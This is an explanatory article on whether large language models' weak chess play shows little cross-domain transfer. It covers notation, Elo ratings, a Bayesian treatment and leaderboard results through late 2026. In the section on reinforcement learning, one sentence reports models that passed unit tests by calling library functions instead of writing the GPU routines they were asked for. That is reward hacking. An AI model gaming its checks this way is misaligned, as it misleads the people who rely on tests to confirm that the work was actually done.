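# Whether poor chess play by large language models is evidence against cross-domain transfer of general intelligence

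## Language models, chess and the idea of transfer

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of it. The same model can translate a letter, write software, work through a proof and play chess, provided the task is in words or symbols, but its skill varies a good deal between tasks. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) contrasted language models' near-expert mathematics and coding with their chess, which was so weak that many of the models tested could not reliably beat an opponent that chose its moves at random. Some people take this kind of gap as a sign that skill gained in one field does not carry over to others.

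Chess was an early test of machine intelligence. *CHESSQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) traces the practice to the 1950s, when Claude Shannon and Alan Turing wrote about how a computer might play. Researchers then measured progress by matching programs against increasingly strong human players. Chess lost most of that role after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, because the programs that overtook human players were built only for chess and their strength was no evidence of ability at anything else.

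### How a language model learns

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that the token that actually follows becomes slightly more probable. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. Through this process the model picks up grammar, geography and whatever else helps prediction, without being taught each subject separately.

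A language model picks up some chess from its training text. If that text includes game records, then predicting the next token of a record means predicting a move that a person made. Wen and colleagues think it almost certain that the training text of language models has included the standard chess notations. This incidental exposure differs from chess-specific training, which means any deliberate training on chess games, puzzles or engine evaluations at any stage.

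After pretraining, developers usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a score for each answer determines how the weights change. In one form, the scores come from human judgments. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses an automatic check instead, as the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the basic procedure. Each problem comes with a known answer. The model writes out its working and then puts its final answer in a marked place, where a program can find it. The reward is 1 if this matches the known answer and 0 if it doesn't. The weight update then makes outputs like the successful ones more likely.

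In this basic version, nobody grades the working. A habit such as double-checking a step becomes more common only because the answers that come after it are right more often. Developers commonly use this kind of reinforcement learning to produce reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a long chain of working before they answer.

Mathematics and coding suit this stage because a program can mark the answers. It can compare a numerical answer with the correct one, or run code against unit tests, which are small checks that the code does what the task requires. The model can therefore attempt enormous numbers of problems without human marking. However, models can sometimes pass the tests without doing the task as intended. *TritonRL* (2025) mentions models that were supposed to write low-level routines for graphics processors but called ready-made library functions instead.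 Where no reliable checker exists, as with the quality of an essay, good rewards remain hard to obtain. *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward* (2026) tries to get around this difficulty by drawing the reward from the model itself.

As with mathematics and coding, a developer who wanted to train a model on chess by this method could check its play automatically. The rules determine who has won, and a strong chess program can grade each move.

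### How a language model plays chess

A language model has no board in front of it, so somebody has to turn the game into text. The two usual formats are FEN (Forsyth–Edwards Notation), which describes one position, and PGN (Portable Game Notation), which records the moves of a game. Readers of the internet newsgroup rec.games.chess, in the *Portable Game Notation Specification and Implementation Guide* (1994), set down the rules for both. One of their examples is a position with only three pieces left:

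`4k3/8/8/8/8/8/4P3/4K3 w - - 5 39`

The long first block lists the eight rows of the board, starting from Black's side, with a slash between rows. Lowercase letters stand for Black's pieces, capitals stand for White's, and digits give the number of consecutive empty squares. So `4k3` is four empty squares, the black king, and three more empty squares. The next five rows are empty. The row after them has a white pawn in the middle (`4P3`), and the last row has the white king directly behind the pawn (`4K3`). The `w` means White moves next. The first dash means neither side can still castle, and the second means no pawn has just advanced two squares, which would matter for the special capture called en passant. The 5 is the number of moves by either side since the last pawn move or capture, which is used for the fifty-move draw rule. The 39 is the number of the move about to be played.

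A PGN record looks different. The newsgroup's sample is a game between Bobby Fischer and Boris Spassky in Belgrade in 1992, and it begins:

`1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5 a6`

In a move list, each number is followed by White's move and Black's reply. N stands for knight and B for bishop, pawns have no letter, and the last two characters name the square where the piece lands. A FEN position gives the model the whole board at once, but from a move list it has to work out where every piece now stands, and a mistake in doing so can spoil an otherwise sensible move.

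The model replies with a move, again as text. Many tests ask for a notation that gives the starting square and the destination, so `e2e4` means the piece on e2 goes to e4. A model may produce those four characters straight away. A reasoning model first writes out its working, which may list several candidate moves and the opponent's likely answers to each. Nothing in the way either model generates text prevents an illegal move, so whoever runs the test must decide how to handle one.

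That policy is part of the scaffold, meaning the prompts, tools and retry rules used to make a model play. In the standard arrangement of Kolasani and colleagues, the model can ask for a picture of the board, ask for a list of the legal moves, or submit a move. It gets up to three attempts to give a valid response at each step and up to ten steps per turn, and it forfeits the game if it exceeds either limit. It sees no record of earlier moves. These details have large effects. Against a random mover, OpenAI's o4-mini, on its low reasoning setting, scored 73 per cent under the standard arrangement (draws count as half). It scored 97 per cent when the prompt included the board and the legal moves, and submitting a move was the only action. Each figure rests on only 30 games, but the gap is large enough that any result should be reported with its scaffold.

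Test results also depend on the choice of positions. Popular openings appear often in game records, so a model may play them well simply because its training data contained the same moves. An out-of-distribution position is unlike those the training data are likely to contain, such as one with randomly placed pieces. Testers use such positions to distinguish recall from the ability to work out moves.

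Researchers use chess engines, which are programs built only to play chess, as opponents and judges. Stockfish, the best known, searches a vast number of possible continuations and gives each position a value, usually in hundredths of a pawn. Kolasani and colleagues used Komodo's Dragon 1 as an opponent of adjustable strength and Stockfish to judge the moves. They counted a move as a blunder if it cut the player's estimated chance of winning by 30 percentage points or more.

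### The Elo rating

Chess players measure strength with the Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. It is a number for playing strength, such that the difference between two ratings predicts the expected score. A win counts as 1 point, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. If player A has rating Ra and player B has rating Rb, then

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

Suppose A is rated 1700 and B is rated 1500. The exponent is (1500 − 1700)/400 = −0.5, and 10 to the power −0.5 is about 0.316. A's expected score is 1/(1 + 0.316), or about 0.76, so A should take about 76 points from 100 games and B the other 24. The official conversion table of the international chess federation (FIDE, 2023) gives the same figure. The formula uses only the difference between the ratings, so a player rated 2700 should score the same against one rated 2500.

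To rate a language model, researchers have it play an engine whose rating they treat as fixed, then use the Elo formula to find the rating at which the model's expected score would equal its actual score. A model that scores 64 points in 100 games against an engine set to 750 would be rated about 850. Kolasani and colleagues also added 35 rating points to their results because their models always played Black, and White has a small advantage from moving first.

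The table below gives a rough idea of the scale. Its human entries range from a novice to grandmasters, who hold the highest title in chess. The grandmaster figures are for the three grandmasters whom FIDE (2026) listed among the biggest climbers in September 2026. For the engine, the table uses *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) and Banks (2026), *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*.

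| Player | Rating | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Program that moves at random | about −122 | Kolasani and colleagues, on the scale of the website chess.com |
| Novice | about 500 | German national scale |
| Average chess.com user, 2025 | 611 | chess.com |
| Average club player | about 1500 | the US federation's original target |
| Grandmasters | 2536 to 2653 | FIDE |
| Stockfish 12 | about 3549 | *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* |
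| Stockfish 18 | 3829 or 4093 | Banks, two lists for chess with shuffled starting positions |

These numbers are not all on the same scale. A rating describes results within a particular pool of players, and FIDE itself calls its scale arbitrary. In the last row, the same version of Stockfish has ratings 264 points apart on two lists that the same group of testers maintains. A chess.com rating of 1500 is also not equivalent to a FIDE rating of 1500, and FIDE publishes no ratings below 1400. The gap between engines and people is certainly very large, but its size is especially uncertain because the engine lists are based on games between engines. In 2020 the developers of Stockfish estimated that version 11, running on an ordinary four-core computer, could match the human champion with a thousandth of the champion's thinking time, and the program has become considerably stronger since.

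### What transfer means

Cross-domain transfer is improvement in one domain caused by training in another. Someone who is good at both mathematics and chess may have practised both, so one skill may not have contributed to the other. Establishing transfer requires comparing two learners who are alike except that only one had the training in question. Transfer is therefore the difference between their skill levels, not how skilled either one is. If a geometry course raised a chess player's rating from 300 to 600, that would be transfer, even though the player would still be weak.

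Transfer comes in two forms that call for different tests. Immediate transfer is performing well in a new domain on the first attempt. For example, an Italian who has never studied Spanish can follow a good part of a Spanish newspaper. Transfer of learning ability is learning a new domain faster because of training elsewhere, even if the first attempts are poor. A violinist who takes up the trumpet sounds as bad as any other beginner on the first day, so a test then would show no transfer. But she can already read music and keep time, and after a year she will probably be well ahead of a classmate who started with no musical training.

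A language model's weights normally stay fixed while it plays chess. It can use information in its prompt, such as a reminder of the rules, but it needs further training to improve from one hundred games to the next. A match against an engine therefore mainly tests immediate transfer, and does so imperfectly, because a model that was pretrained on chess games is not quite making a first attempt. To measure transfer of learning ability, a researcher would have to take two copies of a model, train one of them on mathematics, give both the same chess-specific training, and compare how quickly they improve.

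## The argument that weak chess shows little transfer

Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Language models are excellent at mathematics and coding.
2. Chess calls on overlapping abilities, such as searching through possibilities, planning ahead and calculating exactly.
3. AI laboratories have little reason to train their models for chess, so a model's skill at it must come mostly from elsewhere.
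4. If training in mathematics and coding had given a model general ability, that ability would therefore show in its chess.
5. It does not show, because the models play badly.

The conclusion is that training in mathematics and coding does little to improve a model's chess. Extending this to other fields where nobody trains the models, such as an unfamiliar job, also requires assuming that chess is typical of those fields.

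Language models' strength in mathematics and coding is not in dispute. The research organisation Epoch AI combines models' results on many benchmarks (standard tests) into one index, with separate versions for mathematics and software engineering. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led on software engineering with 167 to Astra's 164.

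Whether language models play chess badly depends on the model and the date. In December 2025, Kolasani and colleagues rated OpenAI's o3, on its low reasoning setting, at about 758, a little above the average chess.com user. By April 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro led two chess leaderboards. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, recorded its rating as 1869 on one and 1511 on the other, the benchmark of Kolasani and colleagues, where the previous leader, GPT-5, had 1087. If these ratings are roughly comparable to those in human clubs, Gemini 3.1 Pro played like a club member. For 2026 models, then, "weak" has to mean weak compared with their performance in mathematics.

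### Who makes the argument

Kolasani and colleagues cautiously conclude that the models they tested could not generalise their strong reasoning well enough to be as impressive in chess as in other domains. Even so, much of a model's chess ability could come from training in other subjects. Their results provide weak evidence of this. Against an opponent that moved at random, reasoning models won 45 per cent of their games on average and other models under 1 per cent, and developers commonly produce reasoning models by training on mathematics and code. The comparison isn't controlled, because the two groups of models differ in other ways too. Failures to follow the test's instructions ended 72 per cent of the other models' games and only 24 per cent of the reasoning models' games, so part of the advantage had little to do with chess.

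In *LLMs Suck at Deep Thinking Part 3*, Lunt (2025) separates shallow thinking, which applies rules of thumb the thinker already has, from deep thinking, which explores a vast space of ideas and discovers new ones. Lunt argues that language models have improved a great deal at shallow thinking, which is enough for exams and simple games, but very little at the deep thinking that chess requires.

To test this, Lunt ran six small tournaments between four OpenAI models, a program that moved at random, and five people who took turns as a single player. Three tournaments used chess, Go on a small board and Connect 4, and the other three used games Lunt invented to resemble them. GPT-5, released in August 2025, took 27 of 30 possible points, and the people took 23.5. The people did better at chess and its invented relative, while GPT-5 did better at Connect 4 and its relative. Lunt takes this as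 support for the distinction but calls the experiment a pilot. Each pair of players met only once in each game, so the human lead over GPT-5 at chess comes from a single game, the only one GPT-5 lost in that tournament.

A broader version of the argument uses tasks much easier than chess. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, an essay from 2025, describes a puzzle in which six pieces slide around a three-by-three grid, and the solver must find the shortest route from one arrangement to another. All five models tested made illegal moves. GPT-4.5 gave 30 moves as the minimum, when 15 were enough. The essay also quotes a player who repeatedly beat OpenAI's o1 at tic-tac-toe with the same trick in one conversation. A schoolchild could do many of these tasks without special study, so lack of practice is a weak explanation for the failures. The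 essay concludes that the models' other training has not generalised.

The sliding puzzle complicates this argument. When Anthropic's Claude was first asked how to solve such puzzles in general, it described a suitable algorithm. Given the same puzzle in the next message, it wrote and ran a program that found the 15-move solution. The model had the relevant ability but hadn't applied it. Poor performance on an untrained task can therefore come from failing to apply an ability as well as from lacking one.

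On the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical writing about AI safety, the discussion *what is the most impressive game llms can play well* began with the question of whether language models had advanced the state of the art in any game. A contributor cited tests against a random mover, in which most models mostly drew and the best, OpenAI's o1-preview, won 47 per cent of the time. One participant had expected decent play from a system that could see the board and a list of legal moves, and considered the results strong evidence against language models. The same participant accepted that this type of neural network could learn chess from careful training on evaluated positions, but thought the important question was whether models had absorbed enough general reasoning to learn it "the hard way, like humans do", by understanding the rules and thinking the game through.

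Critics doubted the tests themselves, because OpenAI's own benchmarking and the very large set of chess games it had mentioned training on suggested that its models should play better. Pretraining teaches a model to continue a text in the style in which it began, so a random opponent's senseless moves could lead the model to continue the record as a game between bad players. Others answered that most records of games against a random mover would presumably show it losing heavily, so a model that imitated them well should win. Neither side had much data. The objection about random opponents is weaker against the later tests by Kolasani and colleagues, whose standard setup hid the earlier moves from the model, although a bizarre position might have a similar effect.

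### Whether general ability should be enough

Most of the disagreement is about premise 4. The rules of chess fit on a page, but they don't indicate which moves are good. Lunt grants this, and thinks that even a superintelligent system that knew only the rules could not immediately play like a grandmaster unless it could run through many games in its head and learn from them.

Calculation alone is not enough to play chess well. A typical position offers about 35 moves, so there are about 43,000 (35 × 35 × 35) possible sequences of a move, a reply and a next move. If a model spent ten tokens on each, it would write more than 400,000 tokens to choose one move. Strong players look at only a few of these sequences because they have learned from experience which to ignore. This kind of experience also helps in mathematics, but language models get an enormous amount of automatically marked practice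 in mathematics and nothing comparable in chess.

Chess may also take a lot of computation to learn. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can treat a whole game as one attempt and reward only the result, which gives little information about which of forty moves lost the game. Chess programs that train by playing against themselves avoid much of this problem. At each position they search through continuations, often find a better move than their first guess, and learn from the difference. A language model that learns from results alone would need many more games to reach the same strength. On this account, a laboratory could produce a strong player if it paid for the training, and models play weakly mainly because none has.

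A related reply is that bad play reflects a limit of in-context learning, which is learning from the prompt alone, for example from the rules of chess and some sample games. In-context learning needs far fewer examples than training does, but it produces much weaker skills, and nobody should expect it to produce a world-class chess player. If this is right, bad play doesn't show how quickly the same model would improve once training changed its weights.

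Supporters of the original argument can accept this reply and still worry about learning on the job. A person who starts an unfamiliar job improves over weeks without retraining, but a model that acquires serious skills only when its developer trains it again will do poorly at such work, however quick that training is.

The weaker the play, the less lack of practice excuses it. Nobody needs years of study to beat an opponent who moves at random. A search a few moves deep, with a crude count of the pieces, is probably enough. Failing to beat a random mover would therefore be a bad sign for general ability, whereas falling short of master strength would not. But most of the models that failed to beat one were not the best at mathematics. In the tests of Kolasani and colleagues, o3 on its medium setting won all 30 of its games against the random mover. DeepSeek-R1 complicates this pattern because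 it was a reasoning model and won only 23 per cent of its games. However, it lost 60 per cent of its games by failing to give a valid response, and the random mover never checkmated it.

### How far weak chess should change a belief

Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change a belief. In this case the belief is that strong transfer exists, the alternative is that there is little transfer, and the evidence is weak chess. The rule is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probabilities of the two possibilities:

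odds after = odds before × P(weak chess | strong transfer) / P(weak chess | little transfer)

The upright bar means "given". P(weak chess | strong transfer) is the probability that models would play badly if strong transfer did exist.

Suppose someone starts with odds of 1:1 between strong transfer and little transfer. They think models would play chess badly with probability 0.3 if transfer were strong and 0.9 if there were little of it. After they see models play badly, the odds become 1 × 0.3/0.9, or 1:3, so their belief in strong transfer falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

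Now suppose that playing chess well takes practice, whatever one's general ability. Models without that practice would then probably play badly even if transfer were strong, so the probability of bad play given strong transfer rises from 0.3 to, say, 0.8. The odds of strong transfer become 0.8/0.9, and belief in it falls only to 0.47. Someone who thinks chess is as likely to need such practice as not should use the average of 0.3 and 0.8, or 0.55. All these numbers are illustrative.

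| View of chess | P(weak chess given strong transfer) | P(weak chess given little transfer) | Belief in strong transfer, starting from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability is usually enough | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.25 |
| Undecided | 0.55 | 0.9 | 0.38 |
| Practice is necessary | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.47 |

Two people can therefore agree about every game a model has played and still disagree about what the games show, because they disagree about how much practice chess requires. Evidence on that question can matter more to the argument than another match against an engine.

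A further chess test also adds less evidence than the first, because the results have a common cause. A model that has never practised chess will do badly at matches, puzzles and endgames alike, so weak play on one makes weak play on the others unsurprising. If three benchmarks each showed weak play, multiplying by 0.3/0.9 three times would therefore lower the belief too far, to about 0.04.

If poor play is evidence against transfer, good play has to be evidence for it. With the numbers in the top row of the table, good chess has a probability of 0.7 given strong transfer and 0.1 given little transfer, so seeing it should raise the probability of strong transfer from 0.5 to about 0.88. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures* seems to reject this, because it treats the failures as strong evidence but any later success on the same tasks as no evidence. That position makes sense only if the laboratories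 have trained their models on those tasks in the meantime, since success is then about equally likely with or without transfer. The rise in chess ratings between 2025 and 2026 therefore has no clear meaning until somebody establishes how much chess-specific training the newer models received.

### Neither trained for chess nor ignorant of it

The premise that laboratories have little incentive to train language models on chess is plausible, since free chess engines already play far better than any person and a chess-playing language model has no obvious market. But a weak incentive doesn't mean that no training happened. Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, quotes a 2023 OpenAI paper saying that GPT-4's pretraining included chess games by players rated 1800 or higher. Selecting games by rating is deliberate, so this was chess-specific training, although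 probably tiny compared with the effort laboratories put into mathematics and code.

Most models seem to fall in between. They have seen plenty of chess, but few developers have said that they trained a general-purpose model to play it well. A supporter of the argument can say that the models played like novices despite a head start over any human beginner, since they had read a great many games and probably much of the advice in chess books. A critic can answer that predicting other players' moves gives a model no experience of having its own mistakes punished, and that a person who had read thousands of game records without ever playing might also lose to a club player.

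The same exposure makes good play hard to interpret, since some of it may be recall. Lunt expected recall to help the models more at the classic games than at the invented ones, but found no such advantage. Lunt's explanation is that even GPT-5 recalled too little about chess to affect its play. With so few games, however, the study could easily have missed a moderate advantage.

Comparisons between laboratories raise a similar difficulty for transfer. In February 2026, *4 AI Numbers that Surprised Me This Week*, in the newsletter Signal to Noise, compared models' scores on a set of chess puzzles. Claude Opus, then among the leading models for coding, had solved 10 per cent, no better than Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of roughly 12 per cent five months earlier. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 49 per cent on its highest reasoning setting. The article argued that chess ability should closely track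 reasoning ability in any model whose developer had not focused on chess after pretraining. Because it clearly did not, the article concluded that the choice of subjects for that later training must matter a great deal.

This is some of the better evidence for the argument, because it concerns a single model that was excellent at coding and very poor at chess. However, nobody outside the companies knows whether GPT-5.2 had chess-specific training, so the gap could have come from other differences, such as how long each model reasoned. The benchmark, Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025), also had a technical fault. An outside audit in October 2026 found that several versions of Claude often ran out of tokens before submitting an answer. Epoch AI changed the procedure and retested every model it could. It described the new scores as broadly similar, which suggests that the fault does not explain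 the whole gap.

Epoch AI considers the puzzles a plausible test of spatial reasoning and planning, which supports premise 2, but says that chess has little broader significance.

### Three different conclusions

"Weak chess shows little transfer" can mean at least three things, and weak chess doesn't support them equally.

If there is no transfer, training a model on mathematics does not change how well it plays chess. Weak play after the training is consistent with this, but cannot establish it without a measurement of the model's play before the training.

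Transfer may be limited, so that mathematical training improves a model's chess, but by much less than it improves its mathematics. Kolasani and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, which fits the advantage reasoning models had in their tests.

Learning ability may transfer to chess even without immediate transfer of playing skill. The model would then play badly at first but improve faster during chess-specific training. A match against an engine cannot reveal this faster improvement. Learning ability can also transfer alongside limited immediate transfer, so evidence for one does not rule out the other.

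| Conclusion | Chess immediately after training in mathematics | Progress during later chess-specific training |
|---|---|---|
| No transfer | Unchanged | No faster than without the mathematics |
| Limited transfer | Somewhat better | May or may not be faster |
| Transfer of learning ability without immediate transfer | Unchanged | Faster |

Match results and puzzle scores can settle how weak a particular model is at chess, but not which row of this table applies to it. Tests of where its play breaks down can show whether it chooses moves badly or has lost track of the pieces. This distinction matters to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who attributes such errors to the lack of a reliable internal model of the world. A model that reasons well about the wrong position may have transferable skill that it cannot use.

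Records of training data can show whether good play might be recall. Experiments with chess-specific training can show how much training a model needs to learn chess, which helps to choose between the rows of the Bayesian table. For example, *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on chess puzzles stopped helping at 25 to 30 per cent accuracy, and suggests that the models had learned too little chess in pretraining. This is evidence that chess is hard to learn after pretraining, but it does not measure transfer.

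Controlled experiments on other subjects come closest to measuring transfer directly. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* compares more than 20 models and finds that, for most of those that succeed at mathematics, the gains do not transfer to other domains. It also reports experiments with models trained on mathematics alone, in which the training method affected how much transferred. Such work can distinguish no transfer from limited transfer in the fields it covers, but chess may differ from those fields.

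Evidence from other games is so far mixed on whether chess is typical. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reports that leading models of mid-2026 barely improved over repeated plays of an obscure card-based game. But ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels in a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. Both tests measured what models can do without retraining between attempts.

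Studies of human players can help estimate the probability that most affects the result of the Bayesian example. If intelligent adults play chess badly without practice, and their strength depends mainly on how much they have practised, then weak chess is roughly what one should expect from an unpractised language model. If general ability alone makes people fairly good players, the models' weakness needs another explanation. People and language models learn so differently that the human figures can only be a rough guide to this probability.

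## How well language models play chess

When Kolasani and colleagues' LLM Chess leaderboard started in 2024, its only opponent was a program that picked legal moves at random. Most models of that year either lost by breaking the rules of the test or reached the limit of 100 moves a side, which counts as a draw. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o won one of its 30 games, lost two and drew 27. Its games lasted an average of 195 half-moves out of a possible 200.

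The reasoning models that followed made far fewer blunders. Kolasani and colleagues found that o4-mini, on its medium setting, blundered on 4.2 per cent of its moves, against 31.3 per cent for GPT-4.1 mini, which is not a reasoning model. It chose Stockfish's preferred move 19.5 per cent of the time, against 4.1 per cent for GPT-4.1 mini. On its low setting, where it reasons for less time, o4-mini blundered on 11.2 per cent of moves. The two settings presumably share the same weights, so the drop from 11.2 to 4.2 per cent came from longer reasoning, not more chess knowledge. Even at 4.2 per cent, the chance of playing 40 moves without a blunder is only about 18 per cent (0.958^40), if blunders are independent of one another.

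Once a few models could beat the random mover reliably, Kolasani and colleagues added the engine Dragon 1 as an opponent. Its lowest level plays at about 250 on the chess.com scale, and each further level adds about 125 points. o3, on its low setting, played 30 games at each of levels 1 to 5 and level 10, a range of about 250 to 1375. Its rating of about 758 comes from these games.

Thirty games do not fix a rating very precisely. If E is the expected score per game and n is the number of games, then

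standard error = (400 / ln 10) / √(n × E × (1 − E))

The standard error of an Elo rating estimated from 30 games against an equal opponent (E = 0.5) is about 63 points, so the 95 per cent margin is about 124 points either way. Lopsided matches are even less informative, because a model that wins every game could be just strong enough to do so or far stronger.

The leaders' ratings have risen quickly since. Saplin's *Can LLMs Play Chess?* reported in a September 2025 update that GPT-5 could beat an average chess.com player. On 27 May 2026, Doroshenko recorded GPT-5.5, on its medium setting, as the new leader with a rating of 1532, 21 points ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 was 774 points above o3 (low) on this scale, so it should score almost 99 points in 100 games against o3 (low).

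### Games between models

Kaggle, Google's data science competition platform, opened its Game Arena in August 2025 with a knockout chess tournament for eight general-purpose models. According to Take Take Take's *Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Tournament*, the first model to reach two and a half points in a match advanced, and no match lasted more than four games. OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 in the final.

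In the *Spectator* column *LLM chess*, Luke McShane (2025) called the play "woeful" but a huge step forward from a couple of years before. Most games ended in checkmate rather than in disqualification for illegal moves. In a game from the final, o3 moved a bishop on move 12 and left its queen where Grok 4 could simply take it. Four moves later Grok 4 captured a pawn with its own queen, which let o3's knight attack Grok 4's queen and king at the same time. Almost all the games began with the Sicilian Defence. McShane supposed that the models were repeating openings people write about, and that they made serious errors once the familiar moves ran out.

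Luck can heavily influence a four-game match, so Kaggle based its ranking on a separate contest in which every model played every other. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* promised more than a hundred matches for each pair, but the organisers' later announcement, quoted by the news site Chessdom, put the number at 40 or more. The models received the position as text, with no tools and no checking of their moves. In 2026 the Game Arena added poker and Werewolf, a party game of bluffing and accusation. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* justified the additions by saying that chess tests reasoning but not social deduction or risk management.

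Another leaderboard, ChessBench.ai, gave the best models much lower ratings than LLM Chess did. In July 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 1149, followed by GPT-5.5 with 1119 and Gemini 3.6 Flash with 1100. These figures come from *ChessBench* (2026), a summary of the leaderboard that Anthropic's Claude wrote. ChessBench.ai also reports a "coherence" score, which multiplies the fraction of a model's moves that are legal by the fraction of its games that contain no illegal move. GPT-5.4 had the highest coherence, 0.915, so at most 8.5 per cent of its games contained an illegal move. The summary wrongly applies this bound to the model with the highest rating. That model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a coherence of 0.81, so up to 19 per cent of its games could have contained an illegal move.

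*ChessArena* (2026), which had 13 language models play more than 800 games, reported the worst chess results for language models published in 2026. None of the models beat Maia-1100, a neural network that imitates human amateurs, and some lost to an opponent that chose moves at random. By December 2026, several newer models had ratings well above Maia-1100's.

### Epoch AI's chess puzzles

A puzzle test asks for one move in one position, which avoids many of the complications of a full game. Epoch AI generated its 100 puzzles by computer so that no model could have seen them. The program starts each game with six random moves by each side, which quickly leads away from the standard openings and produces out-of-distribution positions. Stockfish then plays the rest of the game at a randomly chosen strength, and it makes mistakes at the weaker settings.

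After the game, Stockfish at full strength searches it for positions with a single best move that the weaker version missed. The program discards positions in which the best move captures an undefended piece, or a piece worth more than the one capturing it, because those answers are usually obvious. About one game in five yields a usable puzzle.

The model receives the position in FEN and submits one move. It gets the point only if that move matches the answer exactly, so a player who always chose decent moves but never the best one would score zero.

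When Epoch AI published the benchmark on 10 December 2025, no leading model had reached 40 per cent. In July 2026 Doroshenko recorded a score of 64 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the highest of 55 models.

To put such scores in context, Epoch AI gave five people 20 puzzles each. They worked alone and without an engine.

| Player | Rating | Correct | Average time per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
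| A | 2400 | 15 of 20 (75%) | 2.0 minutes |
| B | 2035 | 15 of 20 (75%) | not reported |
| C | 2265 | 10 of 20 (50%) | 3.2 minutes |
| D | 1700 | 9 of 19 (47%) | 6.5 minutes |
| E | 2000 (chess.com) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 6.8 minutes |

All but E gave ratings from the US federation. D's total is 19 because D accidentally saw an engine's solution to one puzzle. The results follow the ratings only loosely. B outscored C by 25 percentage points despite being rated 230 points lower. This isn't surprising with 20 puzzles, since a score of 15 out of 20 is compatible with a true success rate from about 53 to 89 per cent.

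The people also had a slightly harder test, as models scored on average 5.4 percentage points lower on the puzzles the people received than on the full set. If GPT-5.6 Sol's score dropped by the same amount, it would fall from 64 per cent to about 59 per cent, better than three of these five experienced players and worse than the other two. The people spent minutes on each puzzle and might have done better with more time.

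Version 2, released on 14 October 2026, kept the task but changed the testing procedure. Each model now has a budget of a million tokens per puzzle and gets reminders of how much remains. Many models have a built-in limit of about 128,000 tokens per response. If a response hits that limit, the new scaffold prompts the model to continue, whereas the old procedure could record no answer. A model that uses up its whole budget must submit a move immediately, on its lowest reasoning setting. Epoch AI also replaced the language model that extracted and graded answers with a plain text comparison. It no longer displays the version 1 scores, including the 64 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, because they are not exactly comparable with the new ones. The version of Stockfish used to make the puzzles is unknown because Epoch AI did not record it.

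### The models of late 2026

In early December 2026, a public leaderboard that rates language models on the scale of the chess website Lichess had results for most of the newest models. It calibrates its ratings against programs with known Lichess ratings, including two Maia networks. Each model receives the position in FEN, along with a diagram of the board and all earlier moves.

| Player | Lichess-scale rating | 95% interval | Games | Estimated FIDE rating |
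|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | 2243 | 2038 to 2449 | 13 | 2132 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 2124 | 1845 to 2403 | 6 | 1987 |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | 1996 | 1895 to 2096 | 61 | 1763 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | 1867 | 1637 to 2098 | 11 | 1652 |
| Maia-1900 | 1816 | fixed | 262 | 1560 |
| Maia-1100 | 1628 | fixed | 537 | none |
| Random mover | 400 | fixed | 2,003 | none |

The words in brackets are reasoning settings. GPT-6.2 Astra did not yet have a rating, so its predecessor from September stands in for it here.

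These models no longer play chess poorly by ordinary human standards. If the estimates are about right, Gemini 4 plays like a strong club player, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are somewhat better than the average club player. All of them are still much weaker at chess than at mathematics. Gemini 4 Carbon's estimated FIDE rating is about 400 points below that of the lowest-rated of the three grandmasters in the earlier table, and engines are far stronger still.

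The top ratings may be too high. Eubos, the strongest of the fixed opponents, is an engine rated 2357 that has won 63 of its 64 games and drawn the other. A player whose true rating was 2243 should take about a third of the points against it. Eubos's record would be hard to explain if many of those games were against the leading models, but not if most were against weaker ones. The leaderboard's creator also expects the models to do worse against people, who are better than engines at noticing and exploiting a systematic weakness. The conversion to FIDE ratings relies on a survey of players who have both kinds of rating, so it may not apply to language models.

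A correction of a few hundred points would still leave Gemini 4 well ahead of the average online player. It would matter more for Claude Fable 5.2, whose rating comes from 11 games at its high setting. At its medium setting, it was rated 1198 after losing its only game.

Progress at the top of this list has been slower than the models' dates might suggest. Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026, is rated 2178 on its high setting, and the 65-point gap between it and Gemini 4 Carbon is well within the margin of error. The change over the year came mainly from other laboratories catching up. Claude Fable 5.2 is rated more than 850 points above Claude Opus 4.5, which came out 12 months earlier, in November 2025, and was rated 1010.

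### Why the ratings disagree

Two models appear on three of these leaderboards, and their ratings differ wildly.

| Leaderboard | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Which is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Chess, May 2026 | 1511 | 1532 | GPT-5.5, by 21 |
| ChessBench.ai, July 2026 | 1149 | 1119 | Gemini, by 30 |
| Lichess scale, December 2026 (medium setting) | 2037 | 464 | Gemini, by 1,573 |

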